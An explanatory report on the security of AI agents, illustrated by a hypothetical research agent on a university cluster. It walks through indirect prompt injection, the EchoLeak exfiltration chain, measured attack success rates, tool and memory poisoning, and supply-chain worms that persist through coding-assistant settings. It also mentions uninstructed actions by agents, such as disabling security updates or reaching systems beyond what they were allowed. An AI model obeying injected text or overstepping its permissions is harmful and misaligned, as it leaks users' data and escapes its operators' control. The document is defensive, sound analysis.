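# Security risks of AI agents, and the case for sharing incident lessons across research communities

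## What is an AI agent, and why is it harder to secure than a chatbot?

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step instruction. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces new text in response to a prompt. A chatbot built on the same model returns an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can run code, edit files, query a database or send a message, then read the result and move on to the next action without waiting for a person.

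The term "AI agent" still has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from other AI systems by the kind of assignment they are given. Most AI systems do a task, such as translating a page, in one or a few exchanges, while an agent pursues a goal that takes many steps nobody has spelled out.

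Agent security has become a subject of its own. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked developers and researchers for evidence on it in the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that security concerns hold back their adoption. Respondents also named help with information-sharing as one useful thing government could do.

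### A research agent on a university cluster

In a hypothetical example, a materials scientist has an agent on her university's cluster, a set of linked computers shared by thousands of people. She asks it to collect published measurements for a family of battery materials, simulate each material and compare the results. The agent reads papers and web pages, installs software packages, submits simulation jobs under her account to the scheduler (the program that allocates computing time), and keeps notes so that next week's session can start where this one stopped.

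*ASCEND* (2026) presents one such system, a personal agent for scientific computing, and describes two others. IrisAI is a browser chat through which cancer researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering reach the scheduler, and Operon runs agent sessions for bioinformatics on cluster nodes. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* explains that some agents run on the researcher's own computer and others on the cluster. The materials scientist's agent runs on the cluster. Not every university would allow it. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* rules prohibit agents that submit jobs independently and permit, with restrictions, agents whose every command the user reviews. The US supercomputing centre NERSC accepts coding agents as assistants under the user's direction.

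### The agent loop

A language model on its own turns text into text. It cannot open a file or run a command (*Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a Florida Atlantic University teaching page). The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does those things. It feeds the model text, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. A tool call is the model's structured request for the harness to do something. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, explains how the parts work together. For the research agent, the loop runs as follows.

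1. The harness assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, a list of the available tools with their descriptions, a note on what the agent may touch, the current folder and the scientist's request. Messages carry a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give them.
2. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, for instance a request to run a particular shell command.
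3. The harness runs the command, if its limits allow it, sometimes after asking the scientist for approval.
4. The harness appends the call and its output to the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, prompt back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no further tool call. Bolin mentions that an agent might make hundreds of calls before that happens.

Step 4 matters most for security. The contents of a web page or an error log go into the same text as the scientist's instructions. The harness can label each item by its origin, but the label only guides the model, and no access rule enforces it. The text also has a maximum length. When the conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, so late in a long job the model may be working from a condensed version of what it read at the start.

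Some tools come with the harness, and others are added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources and tools. If a developer puts an MCP server in front of a database, for example, any agent that follows the protocol can query it. The messages are short. An example from the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specifies the operation (call a tool), the tool (search) and the argument (the word "otters"). The same post reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main MCP software kits, which shows how common the standard has become, though not how many agents use it. Bolin notes that Codex puts a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what running code can reach, around its own shell tool only. Tools from MCP servers run outside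 the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

The last two parts of an agent are its memory and its credentials. Memory is whatever the agent stores and later relies on. Here, it is the notes kept between sessions, which the harness adds to later prompts. Credentials are the passwords, keys and login tokens that prove to another system that the agent may act. They tend to work in more places than users expect. According to the Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, a Harvard handbook, a coding agent's login to its model provider is stored in the user's home directory, so it works on every node and in batch jobs.

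### Ways in and ways out

A system's attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker can put something in or get something out. The research agent has many such points, and most of them allow both.

| Channel | Text that enters | Action that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist's session | Requests, approvals, project instruction files | Answers, questions, requests for approval |
| The harness and model provider | Standing instructions, tool definitions, condensed history | Prompts, with any data in them, to the provider's servers |
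| Papers and the web | Articles, pages, search results | Requests to outside addresses, which can carry data |
| Package and code repositories | Code, documentation, installer messages | Installations, which run other people's code |
| Shared file system | Colleagues' data, scripts and readme files | Creating, changing, deleting and sharing files |
| Shell | Command output and error messages | Starting and stopping programs, opening network services |
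| Scheduler | Job status and logs | Submitting and cancelling jobs, spending the group's allocation |
| MCP servers and other agents | Tool descriptions, results, messages | Whatever the connected service permits |
| Notes between sessions | What earlier sessions wrote | Notes that later sessions will read |

The scientist writes very little of what the agent reads. Anyone can publish a web page or a package, and every member of her group can add a file to the shared folder. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), which observed agents on high-performance computing (HPC) systems, found that access to outside material was mainstream among agent users and that agents retrieved code and data more than they searched the web. On a cluster, the rows for repositories and data therefore deserve at least as much attention as the row for web pages.

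Security engineers group what can go wrong under three headings. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can obtain it, and an agent breaches it by sending unpublished data in a web request. Integrity means that data, code and results stay free of unauthorised or accidental change, and a silently altered dataset breaches it. Availability means that a system works when its users need it. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, a guide from the University of Southern California's computing centre, warns that an agent running a heavy computation on the login node, the machine through which everybody enters the cluster, can disrupt work for hundreds of people. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also applies the headings to the agent's internal state. If an attacker can alter the agent's intermediate reasoning or memory, its actions will drift from what the developer intended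 even though every file on the disk is intact.

### What changes from a chatbot

A chatbot can suggest a command that deletes the wrong folder, but a person has to run it and may notice the mistake first. With an agent, the harness runs the command. NIST makes the same distinction in its request, which covers systems whose actions make persistent changes outside the agent itself and excludes chatbots that do not act autonomously. Approval prompts restore the human check, but an agent's speed makes that check harder. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* warns the university's cluster users that an agent can issue commands faster than they can read them, and holds them accountable for each one as if they had typed it. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* counted 23,655 uses of a forced-delete command by the agents of 235 users, 5.6 times as many per user as among humans. Many of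 those deletions were probably routine clearing of temporary files, so the count measures exposure rather than damage.

The agent also inherits its user's permissions. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) explains that on a typical cluster, an agent started under valid credentials has the user's authority over files, tools and network connections. The system checks who is acting and who owns the resource, but not whether the sequence of actions still serves the task. The materials scientist asked for a comparison of battery materials, but her account can also delete the group's archive, so the agent can too. Only the wording of her request indicates that deletion is not part of the task. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's effective authorisation is expressed in natural language, in the instructions and the conversation so far, which conventional access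 controls cannot enforce. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) builds its threat model on this gap. In that model, an agent with valid cluster credentials reads something during authorised work and then takes a different action that the account also permits, without a leaked password or a failed access rule.

An agent's errors also carry forward. Suppose the agent misreads a unit in one of the papers. A chatbot would give the scientist one wrong number. The agent writes the number into an input file, submits sixty jobs with it, plots the output and records in its notes that the material is unstable, and the next session starts from that note. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same pattern for memory, where an agent can act on a flawed premise long after the original source has gone. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability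 *pⁿ*, which is about 37% for *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100. Real agents do better than this when a failed command prompts another attempt, but worse when an error produces no failure message, as with the unit, because every later step builds on it.

Finally, an agent's behaviour is determined only at run time. Scientific workflow software such as Pegasus executes a graph of steps that the researcher declares in advance, so a colleague can inspect the graph before anything runs. An agent revises its plan as it goes. With ten possible tool calls at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, even before counting the different texts that each call might return. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that agents combine tools, data sources and other agents while running, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing. Repeating a test does not settle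 much either. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and because the context and environment vary. An MCP server may even change the list of tools it offers in the middle of a conversation. Testing still finds common failures, but it cannot show that untried combinations are safe.

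Sources disagree about how new the security problems of agents are. *When Agents Handle Secrets* argues that agents need their own threat model and that the one for cloud services cannot be extended to cover them. The Australian Signals Directorate, however, tells organisations to handle agents within their existing cyber security frameworks, and Pustozerova and colleagues concede that none of the differences they list is strictly unique to agents. The sceptical view has some merit, since a shell script also acts with its owner's permissions and can also delete an archive. But a script does what its author wrote, regardless of what is in the web pages it downloads. A chatbot can be influenced by anything it reads, but it has no permissions to abuse. An agent has permissions like a script and can be influenced like a chatbot, while established controls mostly assume that a program has only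 one of these properties. Riggs and colleagues found that most respondents held roughly this middle position, that the old principles still apply but need adapting.

### Subverted agents and uninstructed actions

An agent can do harm because an attacker has subverted it. The usual route is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions; an attacker may also tamper with the training data or plant a backdoor in the model. An agent can also do harm with no attacker anywhere. It takes an uninstructed action, one outside its permitted task that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. NIST's request recognises both, listing hostile data and backdoors alongside the risk that uncompromised models may still threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Australian guidance gives an example of the second kind of harm: an agent with orders to maximise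 a server's uptime switches off security updates, because updates require a restart. Pustozerova and colleagues point to recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. (A person who deliberately uses an agent to attack somebody else poses a separate problem, which both NIST and the Frontier Model Forum set aside.)

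This distinction may be hard to draw in an investigation. Suppose the cluster's administrators discover that the research agent has copied a folder of unpublished data to a public file-sharing site. Perhaps someone had planted an instruction in the readme file of a package the agent installed, telling it to upload the project folder for a "compatibility check". Or perhaps the scientist's disk quota ran out, her jobs began to fail, and the agent moved the folder to the first free storage it found. The system logs look the same in both cases, with her username, an upload command and a time. On a platform like the one in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), where the agent runs under the user's identity, the audit trail attributes the agent's jobs to the user.

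To tell the two apart, the administrators need the trajectory, the ordered record of what the agent read, produced and did. Even that may not be enough. The package's author may have changed the readme since, the harness may have dropped the relevant passage when condensing the text, or the sentence that prompted the action may have entered the agent's notes three weeks earlier. Running the agent again may produce a different result. The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* cites the difficulty of reconstructing what an agent did as a reason for extra safeguards. Some cases are also harder to classify. An honest readme might invite users to send crash logs to the developers, and the agent might send the whole folder. That would be an uninstructed action, but an investigator who has only the text cannot be sure that the author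 was honest.

An organisation that runs agents therefore has to plan for both, without knowing which it will face. Tight limits on what the account can reach and where it can send data would have contained the damage in either case. Most other remedies depend on the cause. A filter for hostile text, for example, does nothing about a full disk. If the administrators wrongly blame the quota, they will raise it and close the case, leaving the poisoned package for the next research group to install.

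## How can text that an agent reads take control of what it does?

A sentence in a readme file can start an upload because the prompt combines the scientist's request with everything the agent has read into one sequence of tokens (word fragments and symbols), with no part reserved for instructions. The model computes the probability of each possible next token from all the tokens so far, and it generates tool calls the same way it generates prose. Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation between instructions and other text. In the indirect form, the attacker puts text into something the agent will read while working, and needs neither an account on the cluster nor any contact with the scientist.

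### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have faced a similar problem for nearly thirty years. Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a library's website builds each command by pasting a visitor's search text into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a book title can change the command, and may be able to read or wipe the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The website sends the command with a placeholder for the title, and the database sets the command's structure without reference to what the visitor typed. The database then treats the visitor's text only as a title to search for and never runs it as SQL, whatever it contains.

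David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models do not separate commands from data as databases can. Engineers can keep the two apart in a database because it executes commands but only stores or compares data. A model only predicts the next token in a sequence, and the markers that label a readme as tool output are more tokens in that sequence. Developers train models to give the user's instructions more weight than instructions inside tool output. This makes a model less likely to obey instructions in the readme, but the probability does not fall to zero.

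In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) present evidence that style may outweigh role markers in a model's internal representation of who is speaking. They trained simple classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which role marker surrounded a piece of text. The training text was identical under every marker, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the marker itself. They then marked all of a short conversation about gardening as user text. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers still assigned an average probability of 85% to reasoning and only 2% to user text.

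The same confusion predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation does not establish the cause, but when they reworded a set of forged passages to keep the argument and remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The gardening test used one small open model, though the other models they examined showed a similar pattern.

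Even with better markers, the scientist would still want her agent to follow some of the instructions it reads, such as the installation steps in a readme, the suggested setting in an error message, or a colleague's note to skip a faulty column. A library's database can refuse to execute anything entered as a book title because the library never needs to run one, but an agent that refused every instruction it read could not install the software. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the task, and an attacker can write a passage that appears to serve it.

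### From a planted passage to a tool call

Suppose somebody wants unpublished battery data and does not care whose. In general terms, an attack on the research agent could run as follows.

1. The attacker posts a preprint on battery materials with a supplementary file, and includes a passage meant for AI agents. White type on a white page would keep it from human readers.
2. The agent, looking for published measurements, asks the harness to download the file. This is exactly the work the scientist requested.
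3. The harness extracts the text and appends it to the prompt as tool output. After extraction, white type looks like any other type.
4. The model produces its next tool call. Because the passage presents the attacker's aim as a step in the comparison, the call reads the group's unpublished results and sends them to an outside address.
5. The harness sees a well-formed call to a permitted tool and runs it under the scientist's account. The file system confirms that her account may read the folder.
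6. The agent carries on with the comparison and delivers the table she asked for.

At step 5, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its permissions on the outsider's behalf. The attacker cannot open the folder, but the agent can. The checks at step 5 cover only the scientist's authority, which is genuine, and not where the idea for the call came from. In conventional software, a developer can often repair this flaw by making the program check the rights of whoever made the request. Here the harness has no reliable way to tell who made it, because the model produced the call from both the scientist's sentence and the attacker's passage. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call, including the research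 agent's shell and scheduler.

The scientist may not notice anything at step 6. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which entrants made 8,648 successful attacks. For most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. A log of the tool calls would show the upload, but such logs are long, and few users read them line by line.

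### Three conditions for data theft

The theft above required access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) identified this combination as dangerous in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The research agent has all three because it can read the group's unpublished results, reads preprints, and can make web requests. Removing any one of the three blocks this way of stealing data.

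If the agent has no access to private data, for example because it works in a separate account that holds only published measurements, the attacker receives only what anybody could have downloaded. If the agent reads no untrusted content, the hostile passage never reaches the model, but an agent that cannot read other people's papers is little use for a literature search. Its own notes may also be unsafe if an earlier session copied hostile text into them. If the agent has no way to send data out, it may still open the folder and attempt the upload, but the request fails at the cluster's network boundary.

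The third condition is easy to underestimate because almost any outgoing traffic can carry data. A web address can contain a stolen password, so just requesting the page delivers the password to whoever owns the site. The rule also covers only theft. A passage can make an agent delete the archive or change a unit in a dataset if the agent reads untrusted content and has permission to write, even if it can't send data out. An agent on a cluster with no outside connection could delete the archive after reading a file that a visitor brought in on a memory stick.

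### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product used by large organisations, met all three conditions. Copilot answers questions from a user's emails and documents by searching them for relevant items and adding what it finds to the model's prompt. The flaw is called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, explains that an attacker needed no login and only had to send the victim one crafted email.

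Copilot read the email as part of its normal search. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that the attack exposed any data in Copilot's context, the material gathered for the answer. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained the private data. When the user's browser displayed the answer, it automatically requested the image, which sent the data out. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to click on anything.

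To complete the theft, the attack had to get past several safeguards, and each had a small gap that let it through. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the wording of the email did not trigger it. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but a Microsoft service on the approved list could fetch the image from elsewhere.

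Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, Microsoft completed the repair in May, and the researchers published their account on 11 June. Information Security Buzz noted that Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gave the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reported no evidence of malicious use. Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, so the repair blocked one attack chain but not the general pattern.

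In this case, the browser sent the data while displaying an answer, and Copilot did not choose a tool to send it. An administrator who checked the assistant's tools for one that could reach the internet would have missed how the data could leave.

### Repeated exposure

A low success rate for one hostile text can still mean a high risk over a year. Let *p* be the probability that a single hostile text succeeds and *k* the number of hostile texts that the agent meets. The agent resists one with probability 1 − *p* and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

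1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this comes to 63%. If better training cuts *p* to 0.1%, the figure falls to about 10%, but it rises back to 63% once the agent has read 1,000 hostile texts. *k* counts only hostile texts, so if one document in 10,000 is hostile, a cluster whose agents together read a million documents a year reaches *k* = 100 in that time.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. In practice, some situations are much more vulnerable than others. Suppose an agent always obeys a hostile text in one type of task and never in 99 others. The average success rate is 1%, but if someone makes a hundred attempts against one randomly chosen task, the chance that any of them succeeds is also only 1%. When vulnerability varies between tasks, applying the formula to the average rate overestimates the chance of success.

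*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents did simulated office tasks in which some of the data contained an attack. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks and trying them on others, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the increase is a good reason to distrust any test with a fixed list of old attacks. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five harmful goals, from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25.

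More recent figures come mostly from system cards, the reports in which developers describe their tests of a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. VentureBeat reported on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted the one for Claude Opus 5. The "If independent" column shows the formula applied to the rate for one attempt.

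| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful goals | 57% | 80% after 25 | nearly 100% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% | The Decoder |
| The same | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% | VentureBeat |
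| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5, the same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% | Schneier |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and the error grows with the number of attempts. Repetition still raises the risk greatly, about tenfold over 15 attempts for the two newest models in the table.

An attacker who learns from failure is more likely to succeed on later attempts. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated this in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. Defences that let through 7% of single attempts failed in every campaign of up to 25 attempts by an adaptive attacker. The result depends heavily on their assumption that defences weaken with each attempt, and one of their tests on a real model contradicted it.

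Better evidence comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), in which a group of AI agents searched for successful injections and shared what they learned. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, the attackers succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. If every attempt had the same chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 26 within 320 attempts. Part of the gap could be luck, since there were only 100 scenarios, but some scenarios were more vulnerable than others, which should have pushed the number below 26.

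Agents also don't fail independently of one another. If every research group on the cluster uses the same model, a text that hijacks one agent will probably hijack many. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. For the same average rate of incidents, shared weaknesses make both months with no incidents and months with dozens more likely than they would be if agents failed independently.

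### What the measured rates depend on

The competition ran for three weeks, with 464 participants making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, and success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for one-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But the rates also include participants' rough first drafts, and skilled attackers succeed more often than the average participant.

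The measured success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 varies widely with the design of the test. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 2.5% when the organisers replayed 2,679 selected attacks that had each worked on at least one model, and 4.7% on Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks. Anthropic reported 8.0% for the model operating a browser against an attacker that adapts, and 1.4% with improved safeguards around the model. All of these figures may be accurate, but a buyer who compares 0.5% for one product with 8.0% for another can't tell which is safer if the figures come from different tests.

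Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the agent's working environment. Attacks on Opus 4.6 often succeeded when it was operating a screen, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the later Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. These results don't show that the newer model is weaker, because a different attack can account for the difference.

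Comparisons within one test are more informative. On the benchmark that Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes. Anthropic, which makes Opus 5, also published the comparison. The organisers of the earlier competition had given each developer the attacks on its own models, so some of Opus 5's lead may reflect familiarity with this style of attack. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the percentages describe OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of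 a breach in use.

Cheaper and older models do much worse. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in compromise on average, with 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for a light version of Gemini 3.1. A language model judged which runs were compromised, and the average was only 15.4% when judged by a set of fixed rules. Even when a model resisted attacks, its proper work could suffer. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 52.6% of its proper tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% otherwise, so a hostile text can disrupt an agent's work without taking control of it.

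The most optimistic result so far comes from Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The result led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero failures in 129 would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. More importantly, the result applies only to the attackers in that test. Gemini 4 Argon also had a perfect record over 150 attempts per scenario when Kurakin and colleagues used weaker Gemini models as attackers, but its resistance fell to 87% when Argon itself was the attacker. A test with this year's attackers is therefore weak evidence of how a model will fare against next year's. A deployed system could do better than 87%, because the researchers had switched off the safeguards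 around the Gemini models and most of the attackers' goals were harmless actions, which a model may have less reason to refuse.

A victim can also see far fewer attempts than an attacker makes. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. But an attacker with access to the same model can refine the attack elsewhere and publish only the passage that succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, so the attacker need not know which model the victim uses. When the competition's organisers replayed successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally beaten, they worked at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. The materials scientist's agent would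 have a different conversation history from the one in the attacker's tests, which should lower the odds. Even so, the relevant *p* for a well-tested passage in a preprint could be much closer to 50% than to 0.5%, and the agent has to read it only once.

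## What do tools, memory, plug-ins and other agents add to the attack surface?

The hostile preprint was harmless until the agent opened it, but other parts of an agent's set-up give an attacker a more lasting foothold. Tool descriptions are in the prompt before the scientist types anything, and the agent rereads stored notes weeks after writing them. An infected package runs its code regardless of what the model outputs. The agent may also trust messages from other agents more than it would trust a web page.

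### Tool descriptions and tool servers

When the research agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, each described in ordinary language. The model reads these descriptions to choose a tool, so whoever writes them can put instructions to the agent in them, just as the author of a web page can. Researchers call this attack tool poisoning.

Suppose the scientist adds a unit converter from a public registry. It contains no malicious code, but its description includes an instruction to check the user's private login key before every file operation. When she later asks the agent to save a table, the agent follows this instruction and uses its ordinary file tool to read the key into the prompt, without ever running the converter. A later tool call can then send the key out of the cluster.

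Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested this kind of attack by adding poisoned tools to the genuine tools of 45 live MCP servers. Some imitated a common function, such as a clock, and told the agent to do something else before using it. Others posed as a background check that applied to a whole class of actions, or changed one detail of a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient. Over 1,348 test cases and 20 model configurations, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. More capable models were often more susceptible, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their being better at following instructions.

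These models are now old, and newer ones resist other kinds of injection much better, so 36.5% is a poor guide to a current product. The study also counted an attack as successful once the model issued the harmful call, even if a harness might have blocked it. The study's finding about wording may stay relevant for longer. When the researchers moved hostile texts from existing prompt-injection benchmarks into tool descriptions, almost none worked. Those texts contained only a harmful command, while an effective description also specifies when to act and gives a plausible reason. A registry that screens its entries with the old texts could therefore miss harmful ones.

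Tool poisoning requires the victim to connect to a server that the attacker controls or has altered. Giving new tools little access does not help much, because the agent does the damage with a tool that is already trusted. Reviewers may also miss the instruction hidden in the new tool's description. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists invisible characters and look-alike letters among the ways to hide it, and some interfaces never display the full description. Afterwards, the log shows only calls to trusted tools. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* says tool poisoning has moved from a theoretical risk to a live attack surface, though it names no victim.

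Tool servers also have ordinary software flaws. Microsoft counts 99 CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, for MCP-related software in 2025, though part of that number must reflect how many people were looking for flaws. A server that pastes a file name into a shell command has the same weakness as the library website that pasted search text into an SQL query. Its developer can repair it in much the same way, but nobody has a comparable repair for a model that follows malicious instructions in a tool description.

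### Memory

Hostile text in a web page normally loses its influence when the session ends, because the next prompt does not include the page. But if the agent has copied the text into its notes, the harness will put it back into later prompts, where it appears among the agent's own records and no longer looks like text from an outside website. Microsoft explains that an assistant then treats the planted instructions as the user's legitimate preferences. This attack, called memory poisoning, requires an agent that stores outside content without checking its source and later retrieves it for a relevant task.

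Bryan, Severi and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published by Microsoft in April 2025. They built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could reply to a message, ignore it or notify its owner, and that decided what to remember. The attacker emailed it a plausible question about technical documentation and announced a new procedure, under which the assistant should quietly forward its future replies about internal code to an outside address. The researchers then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten of which concerned internal code and called for a reply.

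The assistant forwarded 4 of those 10. In the other 6 cases, it had answered without searching its memory. The researchers then changed its standing instructions to encourage it to search its memory before replying, and the success rate rose to over 80%. A developer might well make the same change to improve the assistant.

With only ten emails, the 95% confidence interval for the first rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so the experiment is better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it does. Even a 40% rate would be enough to be useful to a thief, because one planted note has another chance to work with every relevant email. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of five such emails leads to a leak is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

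The owner of such an assistant has little reason to suspect an attack. Bryan and colleagues found that it still handled unrelated emails correctly. Under one version of the planted instruction, it often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, but a reworded version made the behaviour much harder to notice. An investigator who examines the session in which the data was leaked may find only a note, not the hostile email. A planted falsehood is even harder to find, because a wrong conversion factor in the research agent's notes contains no command for a filter to detect.

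### Packages and coding-assistant settings

An attacker who can get code onto the cluster does not need to manipulate the model. When the research agent installs a package, the installation script runs with the scientist's permissions. An attack through a component that the victim installs or connects to is called a supply-chain compromise, and such attacks are much older than agents. Two worms (malware that spreads by itself) in May and June 2026 also used AI coding assistants.

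SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes the first, Mini Shai-Hulud, to a group called TeamPCP. On 11 May, the group exploited weaknesses in how packages are published for TanStack, a set of open-source tools for building web applications. It released 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages. The wider campaign compromised more than 170 packages the same day. SC Media reports over 518 million downloads of those packages, which reflects their popularity, not the number of infections.

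The worm reached the devices of two OpenAI employees, and the attackers stole some credentials from the company's code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that the attackers accessed user data or altered the company's software. OpenAI still had to replace the certificates it uses to sign its Mac applications.

A coding assistant's settings can list commands for the harness to run whenever a session starts. According to an interview in VentureBeat, the worm added itself to these settings in Anthropic's Claude Code and to a similar feature of the editor VS Code. It then ran again each time the developer opened a project, even after the developer had removed the infected package. These commands run without going through the model, so training the model to resist hostile text does not stop them.

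The later worm, Miasma, used configuration files to spread between developers. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that it began when a malicious VS Code extension gave the attacker a GitHub account with access to Red Hat's code. On 29 May, the attacker used that account to put malicious code into packages and change configuration files so that opening a project folder could infect the next developer. The SANS Internet Storm Center counted at least 32 affected packages, with about 80,000 combined weekly downloads.

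Those packages carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of where and how a package was built, so they passed a check that many security teams rely on. SANS Internet Storm Center explains that the records were accurate because Red Hat's own build process had produced the packages, with the attacker's steps included. A valid attestation therefore doesn't prove that nobody tampered with the build process.

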